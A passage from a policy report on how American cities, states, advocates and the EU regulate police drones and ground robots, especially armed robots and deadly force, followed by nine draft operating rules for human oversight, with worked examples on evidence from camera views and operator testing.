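The FAA's basic rules for small drones, called Part 107, require a pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, which limits most programmes to about a mile or a mile and a half from the launch site. A pilot may fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive both limits. In 2019 it let Chula Vista fly up to three miles from a launch site and send up a second drone to replace one with a low battery. Police can also apply for a waiver under separate rules, Part 91, to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Since April 2025 the FAA has approved most of these applications within a week. Approval often used to take months.

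A Part 107 pilot's certificate requires a written exam but no flight training. Miami Beach therefore gives its pilots at least 80 hours of training, and Montgomery County gives a 40-hour basic course plus a 20-hour course for remote operators.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would let drones routinely fly beyond the pilot's sight without case-by-case approval. Operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against hacking (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). Drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas (Ray, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). Many commenters thought this would be confusing.

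The final Part 108 rule was due by 7 December 2026, and a White House office had been reviewing it since July (AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A Transportation Department official had said the rule would closely follow the published proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Until the rule takes effect, police departments need waivers.

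## The rules that cities, states and advocates have written

Aviation rules determine who may fly a police drone and where. They don't cover ground robots, and they barely limit what police may do to a person with either machine. A few American cities and states have tried to fill that gap, and advocacy groups have drafted rules too. Most of the argument has been about weapons, and these rules contain much less about what an operator must see or know before acting.

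### San Francisco, November 2022

A California law that took effect in 2022 requires police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval to use it. San Francisco's police had a dozen working ground robots, which they used to assess bombs and to see in areas with poor visibility. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*. The law still required a policy for these robots, and the draft that reached the city's Board of Supervisors let police use them to kill.

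EFF (2022) published the passage before the vote. One sentence listed when police could use the robots at all, including during arrests, "critical incidents" and urgent situations, and when executing warrants. The next allowed deadly force only if an officer or a member of the public was in imminent danger of being killed and that risk "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots, but it wanted to be able to send in robots carrying explosive charges to "contact, incapacitate, or disorient" a violent, armed or dangerous suspect when lives were at stake.

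The supervisors debated for more than two hours and approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, with two amendments. One required officers to first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect. The other allowed only a limited number of high-ranking officers to authorise deadly force by robot. Supervisor Connie Chan said that state law required the board to approve the equipment, but because the law makes police ask for the board's approval, the board could also have refused.

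A week later the supervisors reversed themselves and banned deadly force by robot. In October, Oakland's police had proposed a similar policy allowing such force, but after a public outcry they dropped it within a week.

### What the wording left open

The deadly-force sentence does not make sense as written, because a risk to life cannot outweigh a "force option". The drafters presumably meant that no other kind of force would end the danger as effectively, but an officer could read the sentence as permission to use the robot whenever the danger seemed serious enough.

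It is also unclear whether the danger to officers includes the danger they would face if they went in, a point on which Calo and Joh disagreed after Dallas. A written policy should have settled this, and could have done so with one more clause that counted only the danger to people where they are at that moment.

The limits on deadly force applied only when police used a robot "as a deadly force option". A department that sent in an explosive charge to disorient someone could call it less-lethal force, and then only the list of permitted occasions would restrict it. That list was so broad, EFF pointed out, that police could have brought armed robots to every arrest and search, and perhaps to protests, depending on how they defined "critical" and "exigent".

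The amendment on alternatives would have let officers conclude that the alternatives would fail instead of trying them. Some such exception is necessary, since nobody should have to try pepper spray first on a man who is about to shoot a hostage. But an officer who decided at the outset that talking was pointless would also have met the condition. As the Los Angeles Times described them, the amendments did not require anyone to write down why the alternatives would fail.

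Requiring a senior officer's approval was an improvement because it made an identifiable person responsible for the decision, but it did not ensure that this person knew any particular facts. The Dallas operation would probably have met the requirement, since the police chief approved the plan while a SWAT officer watched the gunman through the robot's camera. San Francisco's text did not make the approval expire, require the operator to confirm that the facts behind it still held, or require a warning. An operator could have killed someone an hour after a commander approved it, relying on information the commander never saw.

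### The case for a ban

EFF opposes all armed police robots, whether a person or software steers them and whether they carry bullets or tear gas, so better human control would not resolve its objection.

EFF therefore considers San Francisco's ban too narrow. In June 2026 it asked lawmakers to cover drones as well as ground robots and to prohibit every kind of bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions. It also wants cities to stop buying weaponised machines.

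EFF opposes armed police robots mainly because of mission creep, in which police acquire equipment for extreme situations and then use it in ordinary ones. Its examples come from surveillance, such as military-grade drones over protests, so they are indirect evidence about force. American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas. EFF also argues that courts have often failed to enforce the requirement of an imminent threat, which makes it a weak safeguard for a new weapon. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts calls weaponised robots "an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights".

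A ban on armed robots is much easier to enforce than a standard for using them, because an inspector can check a robot or a purchase order for a weapon. To enforce San Francisco's original clause, the inspector would have had to reconstruct what several officers believed about a danger and the alternatives.

But a ban is easy to inspect only if it is defined by equipment, and an unarmed robot can also hurt people. Police can fix an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot in an evening, or fly an ordinary drone into someone's face. A bill that New York City council members introduced in March 2021 would have barred the police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely" to cause death. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other governments. But a rule about likely effects requires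 someone to predict them, and a pilot who uses a magnet to pull a knife from a motionless man's hand may sincerely think that injury is unlikely.

The New York police department's own policy already bars it from arming robots. Council member Jennifer Gutierrez planned a bill to make this ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Without a law, the department can rewrite its policy, perhaps during an incident in which it wants to arm a robot. Her bill would also ban uses of robots likely to cause physical injury, a lower threshold than death. It would not apply to drones, which is a large omission because drones can also carry irritants and Tasers.

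### A moratorium, and a person behind each movement

The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, would also forbid police to use force through robots, but its prohibition could later be lifted. Policing Project's *Force* argues that the risk is unreasonable for now because oversight of American police is weak and the law often shields them from liability. It adds that researchers know too little about how robots that use force affect people. During the prohibition, a task force could study the products on sale, public opinion in the places where police would probably use them, and the safeguards needed before police could use them. It could also propose removing officers' immunity when they cause injuries recklessly or negligently.

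The moratorium fits the evidence better than a permanent ban does, because no experiment has compared how the same officers decide about force in person and through a robot. But the proposal doesn't specify a date or research result that would end the moratorium, so opponents of armed robots could ask for more research forever, and a police-friendly task force could declare the research sufficient after a year.

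The Policing Project also warns supporters of armed robots that if an unregulated department tries one and badly hurts somebody, the public may turn against all police robots, including the ones that search for missing people.

It also has a rule for contact short of force. A robot should not intentionally touch a person without consent, make an object touch them or block their way. The exceptions are protecting that person during search and rescue and keeping people away from a hazard. This would rule out SRI's traffic-stop robot, which keeps a driver from leaving. The Sacramento magnet is harder to judge, because taking the knife could count as keeping the man from a hazard or as disarming him for an arrest.

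Most police robots will never use force, and Policing Project's *Accountability* is unusual in covering uses that don't involve it. It says human operators should decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people. If software helps to choose an area to patrol, a human must remain in the loop. The robot may avoid obstacles by itself. This division makes sense because a person still makes decisions such as whether the robot enters a bedroom, while the machine handles only its footing.

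An officer who talks with someone through a robot must also give her name and agency at the start, so a machine that composes its own answers would not be allowed to hold the conversation. Recorded emergency announcements are exempt. Knowing that a person can hear them could matter a good deal to someone who is frightened.

The robot's system should automatically log the operator's commands. For each deployment, the department should record the kind of incident, how it used the robot, the data and analysis involved, and how the incident ended. It should disclose this information to oversight bodies, policymakers or the public. For patrol robots, it should also announce the locations beforehand and explain why it chose them, unless it documents a significant reason for secrecy. State attorneys general or inspectors general could carry out routine audits.

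These logs would show who ordered what, which is one of the questions that tracing raises, but they would help less with tracking. A log of the commands "forward, stop, open door" doesn't show whether the operator could tell that a child was behind the door. To find that out, an investigator needs the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, including any frozen frames, and the requirements don't mention it.

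The Policing Project asks for "a reasonable degree of control." It acknowledges that courts have probably not yet defined this and suggests that they consult research on how people work with computers and robots. A department that adopted the phrase unchanged would still not know whether one operator may watch three scenes at once.

### The case for permission

In 2024 both houses of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have banned robots equipped with weapons and deliberately made no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He supported sensible limits but wanted police to keep the option of using force with robots. Police Magazine (2024) quotes him as saying that agencies facing armed and barricaded suspects "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", to drive the suspects into the open or protect officers.

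A complete ban would have ruled out the tactic used in the Albuquerque standoff, where an armed man surrendered after a robot released an irritant. Newsom had this sort of case in mind, and it is a good example, but his reason applies only to less-lethal force, and his veto also blocked the ban on lethal force. Legislators could meet his objection by exempting irritants and keeping the ban on guns and explosives.

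Driving a suspect into the open can also be dangerous, as the Dallas team feared when it rejected gas. A permission based on Newsom's reasoning should therefore require the commander to say where the suspect is likely to go and who will be there.

San Francisco's police argued for letting robots use lethal force only in extreme circumstances where it would save innocent lives. A hostage-taking is the clearest example. The supervisors, however, argued mostly about whether the police deserved trust. Rafael Mandelman, who voted in favour, objected to rhetoric that painted the department as dangerous. Board president Shamann Walton, who voted against, saw the robots as one more weapon for use on people of color, the Los Angeles Times reported. Neither argument depended on how well the robot's camera worked.

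Permission is defensible if its conditions exclude the cases in which waiting would work. None of the permissive proposals contained such conditions. They relied on the terms "imminent", "extreme" and "last resort", which a worried commander can apply to most armed standoffs.

### The laws already in force

North Dakota's 2015 drone law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons. Its sponsor wanted to bar all weapons, but legislators narrowed the ban after police lobbied against it. The law therefore does not bar Tasers, irritants or rubber bullets. It classifies weapons by their intended effect, but less-lethal force can also kill, and a drone pilot may be too far away to notice that someone has stopped breathing.

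A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon" without authorisation from the FAA. A weapon qualifies if it can readily cause death or serious bodily injury. Guns and explosives clearly qualify, but a small canister of irritant may not. The law does not apply to ground robots, so it would not stop a police department from using one to carry a bomb to a suspect.

A bill in the US Senate would explore loosening this restriction. The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, sponsored by Senator Jim Justice, would have the FAA review drones with "non-lethal devices" for police facing an active shooter or a hostage-taker (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2026). The FAA can judge whether a drone flies safely with a Taser attached, but the review would also need people who study perception and the use of force to judge whether the pilot can tell the shooter from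 a fleeing teacher.

Ohio's House Bill 251 requires police to get a warrant for a drone search whenever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). This rule is easy to apply to a small drone inside a house, since an officer walking through the same rooms would need a warrant or an emergency. It is harder to apply to a drone hovering above a fenced garden, which resembles both an officer standing in the garden and one looking down from an aircraft. An officer usually needs a warrant to enter the garden, but the US Supreme Court has let officers look into one from an aircraft without a warrant.

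A warrant requires a judge to approve the robot's entry based on written reasons. It is the oldest form of human control in this field and in some ways the best documented. But it covers only entry, and does not ensure that the operator can see well enough to do anything else once the robot is inside.

California's equipment law requires a department to publish a policy, elected officials to vote on it, and a yearly report on how police used the equipment, but it sets no standard for robots. San Francisco's clause became public because of this law. In a state without such a law, a department could adopt the same two-sentence clause as an internal order, and outsiders might learn of it only after a death.

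### What the Massachusetts bill covers

Massachusetts has come closest to a general state law on armed robots. Its House of Representatives passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. A version from the previous session died in a House committee at the end of 2024.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime for anyone to manufacture, sell, possess or operate a robot carrying a weapon. "Weapon" includes irritants and impact projectiles as well as guns and explosives, and "robotic device" covers ground robots and drones, whether they follow commands or react to their own sensors. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody.

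When someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, police may use an armed robot only for "the destruction of property". This exception is narrower than the *Gazette* suggested when it reported that police could still use weaponised robots for bomb disposal "or imminent threats". Police could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to shoot, spray or bomb the hostage-taker, so what police did in Dallas and Albuquerque would have been a crime in both cases. A determined lawyer might still argue that a charge meant for a wall was lawful even though a man was leaning against the other side.

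Another clause forbids anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. Police could violate it by using a robot dog to hold a door shut against a suspect, even if the alternative was to put an officer with a gun in the doorway.

The warrant rule in H.5444 is narrower than the bill's presenter, Representative Michael Day, described. It applies only to a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon or disrupter technology". (A disrupter is a device that bomb squads use to break up a suspected bomb; the bill does not define it.) Day said police would need a warrant to send a drone or robot anywhere that an officer would need one, and the ACLU of Massachusetts had described an earlier version in similar terms. Under the text of H.5444, an ordinary camera drone in someone's living room falls outside the rule, and police would have to follow only the constitutional law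 that already applies.

The reporting duty has the same limit. Every quarter, police would have to report each use of an armed robot, including the time, target, purpose and legal reason, and whether they had a warrant. They would not have to name the person who approved it, describe what the operator could see or say whether anyone was hurt. The deputies who took a knife from a man's hand with a magnet would not have had to report it, because a magnet is not designed to injure or threaten anyone.

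The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exemption itself, and the list omits clause (i), on bomb disposal. Read literally, the bill would let a bomb squad use an armed robot on a real bomb but not practise with it. The state's secretary of public safety would have to write detailed regulations and could perhaps soften this restriction, but correcting the bill would be safer for officers, who could face a mandatory sentence.

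The Senate has moved more slowly than the House. The bill went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there after formal sessions ended on 31 July. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, a law firm's analysis, suggested that the robot provisions could instead pass as part of the state's economic development bill. In mid-November that bill was still with negotiators from both chambers, who have until 5 January 2027 to finish, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Unless the negotiators include the robot provisions, or the Senate acts on H.5444 separately, supporters will have to start again in the next session.

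Proposals in other states differ on whether such a ban should apply to police. A New York bill would have banned civilians from weaponising robots but exempted the police, while a Montana proposal also covered local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

### Europe's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the result, and stop the system. Police forces that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is close to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about responsibility, authority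 and ability.

The EU AI Act classifies systems by use, so Article 14 does not apply to a machine merely because it is a police robot. A robot dog that an officer steers by joystick is probably not covered. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of these includes recognising faces at a distance and software that dispatches police to emergency calls or ranks the calls. A program that decides which calls get a drone could therefore be high-risk even though the drone only films. Software that outlines a gun in a video is harder to place because the list does not clearly include object detection, even though such an outline could lead an officer to shoot.

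For face recognition at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate, so the strictest check may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list.

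### What companies promise

Where no law applies, a manufacturer's policy may be the only restriction on arming a robot. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their products. Boston Dynamics later testified in favour of the Massachusetts legislation. It had a commercial reason to do so, because a law would also bind competitors that had not signed the pledge and customers who mounted a gun on a robot after buying it.

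In the same year, Axon, which makes the Taser, showed how much a company's internal safeguards depend on its management. Its outside ethics board had voted against even a limited police trial of a Taser-equipped drone. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Axon paused the project amid a national backlash but remained free to resume it.

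In June 2026 Skydio, which supplies whole fleets for drone as first responder programmes, backed away from its earlier position on arming drones. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had led people to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He now thought it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to write such bans. EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict any of its customers, but Bry was answering a question about the military, so applying his answer to police is an inference. EFF's broader point, that police departments and the public cannot rely on a rule that a chief executive can change in an interview, does not depend on that inference.

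Bry's argument has some merit even from his opponents' point of view, because elected officials should decide whether police may arm drones, and a company that refuses to decide leaves the matter to them. In most places, those officials have not addressed it.

The Policing Project would require vendors to be able to disable a robot, or some of its features, if an agency broke the law or the terms of service. A vendor could then stop a department from using face recognition after a court had forbidden it. Disabling a robot during an operation would be dangerous, because a robot that shut down on a staircase would cut off the operator's view and might block the officers' way. Vendors should therefore use this power only between deployments, and only after a court or auditor has found a violation.

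### Who decides, on what information, with what record

Except for the European rule, these texts are clearer about who may decide than about what that person has to know. None of the American texts sets a minimum for what the operator must be able to see or hear.

| Text | Who decides | What that person must know | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, amended draft of 2022 (reversed) | One of a few senior officers, for deadly force | Life is in imminent danger, and alternatives have failed or would fail | A yearly equipment report under state law |
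| EFF's proposed ban | Nobody may approve force by robot | Does not arise | Purchases would show whether a city had bought armed robots |
| Policing Project | A human operator, for movement and conversation; nobody, for force | Left to "a reasonable degree of control" | Automatic log of commands, and an account of each deployment |
| Ohio HB 251 | A judge, unless an exception applies | Grounds for a warrant to search in person | The warrant |
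| Massachusetts H.5444 (pending) | A judge, where an armed robot's entry or surveillance needs a warrant; otherwise the police | Grounds for the warrant; an imminent threat before destroying property | Quarterly report on armed robots only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A trained person who can override the software | The system's limits, what its output means and the risk of automation bias | Automatic logs kept by the system |

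## Turning the conditions into operating rules for a police unit

A police unit that wants a minimum standard for what its operators must see and hear has to write one itself. The nine draft rules here show what such a standard might contain. No department has tried them, and their numbers are placeholders, which a unit should replace with its own measurements. Each rule comes with a reason and a test that an outsider could run. In these rules, "acting on a person" means taking something from them, blocking their way, touching them or using force.

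### What the robot may do by itself

> Rule 1. Software may keep the robot upright, steer it around obstacles and hold its position. A named person decides each time whether the robot enters a home, opens a door, or follows, speaks to or acts on someone. Software never starts a use of force.

The decisions reserved for a person are the ones that affect someone in the house. Rules that list functions also work better than rules that classify whole machines. An unsigned, undated copy of Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* excludes "autonomous or partially autonomous robots" from its scope. A robot dog places its own feet, so if Oakland bought one, the order's detailed robot rules might not apply to it. The order's ban on software that identifies people, for example by face or gait, might not cover the robot dog either.

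To test compliance, an auditor picks 20 doors that the unit's robots have opened and asks who ordered each opening. Each opening that can't be traced to a named person counts as a failure.

### Three people, and who may refuse

> Rule 2. When a robot may act on a person, one officer operates it, a second observes, and a commander who does neither job gives approval. The operator and the observer can each stop the robot. An operator who cannot see, hear or steer well enough must say so, and nobody may order her to continue.

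Existing manuals require less. The California Highway Patrol requires a supervisor's permission before a drone deployment but lets the pilot fly without a crew, and only suggests extra roles for complex missions. The FAA's *Part 107 PSO SO Checklist*, for public safety agencies that want a waiver, separates the roles of pilot in command, person at the controls and observer. It also requires a "Responsible Person" to accept direct responsibility for safety. But a police observer should watch the suspect, rather than the aircraft and other air traffic as an aviation observer does.

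Oakland's order normally requires approval from a lieutenant or above, and operators are "encouraged" to speak up when they cannot operate a robot safely. That encouragement is weak when a lieutenant is waiting for the operator to move the robot. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Operators are in that position if they may object but not refuse to operate the robot.

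*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) adds redundancy, or built-in backup, to the original theory. In Dallas, the backup meant that either of two officers could set off the explosive alone. Rule 2 instead lets either officer stop an action but requires approval to start one.

Trainers can test the rule by disconnecting the robot's microphone and having a commander order the operator to take a knife from an actor's hand. The operator passes if she refuses.

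Three people is a lot for a small department, and the Stockholm SWAT team could hardly spare one. The rule therefore lets a single officer look around an empty warehouse.

### What they must know first

> **Rule 3.** Before the robot acts on a person, the operator and observer confirm that they have a live picture showing both of the person's hands, a second view from another position or kind of sensor that agrees with it, and working two-way sound. They also confirm that they have tried to talk to the person, left time for an answer, and checked for anyone else the action could hurt. The commander's approval covers one action and lapses after two minutes, or at once if the person moves or the picture freezes.

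The requirement to see both hands follows good practice by a Dallas drone pilot. Police1 quotes the pilot telling officers that a man had a phone in his right hand and that "his other hand is empty". If the pilot had mentioned only the phone, officers would not have known whether the man was holding something in his other hand.

The check for other people guards against shifting risk from officers to bystanders. In Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, an FAA official says agencies asking for flight waivers regularly "transfer the risk" in this way while claiming that safety requires it. An operator who sprays irritant into a flat with a baby in the next room likewise shifts risk from officers to the baby.

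If the law allows armed robots, Isaacs and colleagues would lock the operator out of the weapon until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it complies with the guidelines. The weapon should lock again when the approval lapses. Otherwise a commander could unlock it at the start of a siege and leave it unlocked for hours.

Trainers can test the rule with SAGAT, the freeze-and-ask method, by asking where the actor's hands are and who else is in the room.

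### What a second view is worth

Rule 3 asks for two views because one view can leave a surprising amount of doubt. Suppose that 30% of the men whom callers report in some kind of incident really are armed. A good camera view shows a weapon for 80% of armed men but also, wrongly, for 20% of unarmed ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

Out of 100 such men, 30 are armed and 70 are not. The view appears to show a weapon for 24 of the armed men and 14 of the unarmed ones. If the operator sees what looks like a weapon, the chance that the man is armed is therefore 24 out of 38, or 63%.

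A second view of the same quality, with independent errors, again shows a weapon for about 19 of the 24 armed men and 3 of the 14 unarmed men. A man who appears armed in both views has an 87% chance of being armed. If the views are degraded, so that each shows a weapon for 65% of armed men and 35% of unarmed men, the same calculation gives much lower chances.

| View | Before looking | One view shows a weapon | Two independent views show a weapon |
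|---|---|---|---|
| Good (80% hits, 20% false alarms) | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Degraded (65% hits, 35% false alarms) | 30% | 44% | 60% |

Two degraded views therefore provide slightly less evidence than one good one, and the operator would need five independent degraded views to pass 87%. If she can wait for the man to step into the light, she will learn more than by staring at the dark picture, but waiting helps only if it brings new information. If the second good view shows no weapon, it cancels out the first and the chance returns to 30%.

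Two looks through one bad camera are not independent, because whatever caused the first mistake is usually still there. If glare makes a phone look like a blade, it will probably look like a blade ten seconds later. Suppose that half the time the second look repeats the first result, and the other half it is independent. Two sightings then raise the chance from 44% to only 49%, instead of the 60% that two independent looks would give. If the second look always repeats the first, the chance stays at 44% however often she looks.

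People can also copy each other's mistakes. Officers in Taylor's experiment often saw a gun after being told over the radio to expect one. The observer should therefore write down what she sees before she hears the operator's opinion.

How often people are armed on a given type of call matters as much as how good the camera is. On a welfare check where 5% of people are armed, two good sightings of a weapon raise the probability that the person is armed to 46%, so they are still slightly more likely to be unarmed. Even someone who is certainly armed may not be threatening anyone, so no probability in the table is enough to justify force.

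### Using the time that distance provides

> Rule 4. While nobody is within the person's reach and his condition is not getting worse, the commander talks and waits before approving anything else. Every 15 minutes she records the possible benefits and risks of waiting longer, and whether he may need medical help.

Isaacs and colleagues call for strong de-escalation requirements because a robot's operator is not in harm's way. They do not say how long police should wait, and no fixed period would suit both a man who is sulking and one who has taken an overdose. The Sacramento deputies had reason to keep their distance from a motionless man with a knife, but he might have been dying. The rule therefore requires police to ask about medical help every time.

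A reviewer can test this rule by giving the log to a commander from another department, with the ending removed so that it doesn't bias her, and asking her at each log entry whether she would have waited. If the entries all use the same words, the commander on the scene was probably writing them by rote.

### When the link fails

Under Rule 5, if the link drops for more than a second, a ground robot stops and locks any tool or weapon, and a drone flies to a place away from people that the pilot chose beforehand. All approvals lapse, and the operator starts again at Rule 3 when the link returns. The screen always shows how old the picture is, and the robot does not act on a person when the combined delay of picture and command is longer than 0.3 seconds.

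Monterey County Sheriff's Office's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* requires staff to establish lost link procedures, which leaves them the hard task of deciding what those procedures should be. The European AI Act, as reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, requires a way to halt a system "in a safe state". The safe state depends on what the robot was doing. A gripper holding a knife should stay closed, but one holding a man's sleeve would trap him if it did. Before each contact, the operator therefore has to choose what the gripper will do if the robot is halted or loses its link.

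When a robot loses its signal in a house with a frightened man inside, stopping is a better default than walking back to where the signal works. The Dutch officers in the mock drug lab liked a robot that could walk back, but one that starts moving when nobody can see through its camera could hit or provoke the man. A robot that stops across a staircase, however, blocks the man's way out and the officers' way in, so the commander should name places where it must not stop.

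Police units can get some evidence about a robot's radio before they buy it. *ASTM E2854/E2854M-21*, a standard from ASTM International, belongs to a set of tests for emergency robots that have to work out of sight, through buildings and under interference. It also lists link security as a requirement. Link security should worry San Diego's SWAT unit, which can use a robot to release chemical agents. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy ICOR Mini-CALIBER Robot*, the signal from this robot to its controller is not encrypted, so a stranger with the right receiver might be able to watch.

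Trainers can test the rule by cutting the link without warning, and they need to do it many times. *Ground Robot Tests*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, typically sets a target of 80% reliability with 80% confidence, though sponsors can choose other thresholds. That may be enough for climbing stairs, but a robot that fails to stop one time in five would still pass ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. To show with the same 80% confidence that the robot fails less than once in a hundred trials, the unit needs 161 successes in a row. This is tedious, but a technician can do it on a bench.

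### Training and testing the operator

> Rule 6. An operator may act on a person only if, in the last three months, she has reached 80% of an expert's score on standard tests and passed the unit's own test of recognising objects through the robot's camera.

NIST and ASTM have developed more than 50 test methods for remotely operated robots. Operator training typically uses ten of them, each lasting five or ten minutes. An operator's score is their task completion rate as a percentage of the rate achieved by an expert from the manufacturer. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and an officer completes 12, the officer scores 60%. NIST suggests calling operators novices below 40%, proficient from 40% and expert from 80%, but leaves it to users to decide who may deploy. It calls these skills "very perishable", which is the reason for the three-month limit.

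NIST (2021) describes a test in which the operator works out of sight of the robot, for instance by turning her back on it, and uses its arm to touch or insert a peg into oversized holes. This is a fair test of handing someone a phone, except that it doesn't account for the person moving or panicking.

NIST's *Introduction to Ground Robot Test Methods* (2022) describes mission success as robot capability plus operator proficiency. This sum overstates what proficiency can achieve, since even a superb operator cannot make up for a camera that shows only a blur. The operator's proficiency score is also measured against an expert's performance on the same robot, so an operator can reach 80% on a robot that even the expert cannot use well. The unit therefore has to test the robot separately, and test whether the operator can tell a knife from a phone through its camera.

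An auditor checks compliance by comparing the dates of each operator's tests with the dates of her deployments.

### How many robots one person may supervise

> Rule 7. An operator watches only one scene with people in it at a time. She may supervise up to four robots on fixed routes, but when one encounters a person who needs attention, she stops the others or hands them to someone else.

Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a display for controlling drone fleets, explains that fan-out depends on how long a robot stays active and how long the operator must interact with it. In its simplest form, fan-out is the first time divided by the second, so if each robot works usefully for 60 seconds and takes 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is four.

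Published figures for the number of robots per operator vary widely. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 in a US military programme, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Skydio, which makes the drones used by Las Vegas police, says in its advertisement *The BVLOS revolution continues* that in September 2025 the FAA let one of the force's pilots oversee up to four drones, and has since approved 12 more public safety agencies for multi-drone flights.

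None of these numbers measures how many *people* one operator can watch. Fan-out counts robots that keep working, so a drone that circles correctly counts as a success even if its operator doesn't notice the man below putting down his knife. A unit can find its own limit by staging events on two screens at once, counting how many the operator misses, and then repeating the test with three screens.

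### Recording what the operator saw

> Rule 8. From launch to return, the system automatically records the operator's screen, sound and commands, every approval, and every loss of the link. The unit deletes the recording after a fixed period unless an investigation, complaint or review needs it.

Current practice can fall well short of this. The San Diego SWAT unit has no equipment to record video or sound from its Mini-CALIBER robot, even though the robot can release chemical agents and a supervisor has to approve every use. If someone complained about the irritant, an investigator would have the approval but no recording of what the operator saw. The city's smaller throwable robot records only if the operator switches recording on, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy FLIR FirstLook (Gen 2)* (2024). Oakland's robots do not record data, according to the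 city's order, although the order does require deployment logs.

Written logs are still useful. The Honolulu Police Department defines a flight log as a record of the operator's and observer's names and a summary of the mission, including any abnormalities. LAPD's *Special Order No. 13* (2022) requires officers to document any use of the equipment it covers, and supervisors to report misuse they witness or hear about.

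Recording everything intrudes on privacy, since the robot may film a family's bedrooms. Isaacs and colleagues would accept full recording with a deletion deadline. This seems right for a robot inside a home, because the family may need the recording more than the police do. A drone on its way to a call can protect privacy by keeping its camera on the horizon.

A police unit can test its recordings by giving an old one to an outsider and asking her to reconstruct who made each decision and what that person could see at the time.

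### Measuring whether oversight works

> Rule 9. Someone outside the unit reviews every act on a person and publishes the findings. Twice a year the unit tests its operators with planted errors, and changes its equipment, training or rules if the results are poor.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide it into a real-time layer, a systemic layer for finding patterns and fixing causes, and a compliance layer for enforcing the rules. Police policies concentrate on the real-time layer. An observer can stop a robot from entering the wrong flat, but the robot may go there again unless someone finds out why it was going there and fixes the cause.

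Serious harm is rare, so a unit needs measures of oversight that don't depend on harm occurring. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI systems as overseers, uses two such measures from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well an overseer tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting a recommendation.

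Suppose software labels people as armed, and trainers plant some wrong labels to test the operators. One operator rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. Another rejects 95% of the wrong ones and 50% of the right ones. They are almost equally good at telling wrong labels from right ones, with sensitivities (d′) of 1.68 and 1.64, but the second is more suspicious of every label. If missed errors are the main danger, the unit may want that suspicion, and training can encourage it. But if both operators see too little, telling them to be careful will not help, and the unit needs a better camera or better light.

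Calvert distinguishes between what operators learn from experience and the changes that designers, trainers and regulators make deliberately. The review should lead to deliberate changes, because when an operator who has learned to work around a bad microphone is on leave, the replacement may not know how to do the same.

### A barricade from arrival to end

In this invented case, a neighbour reports shouting and a man with a knife. He is thought to be alone in the house.

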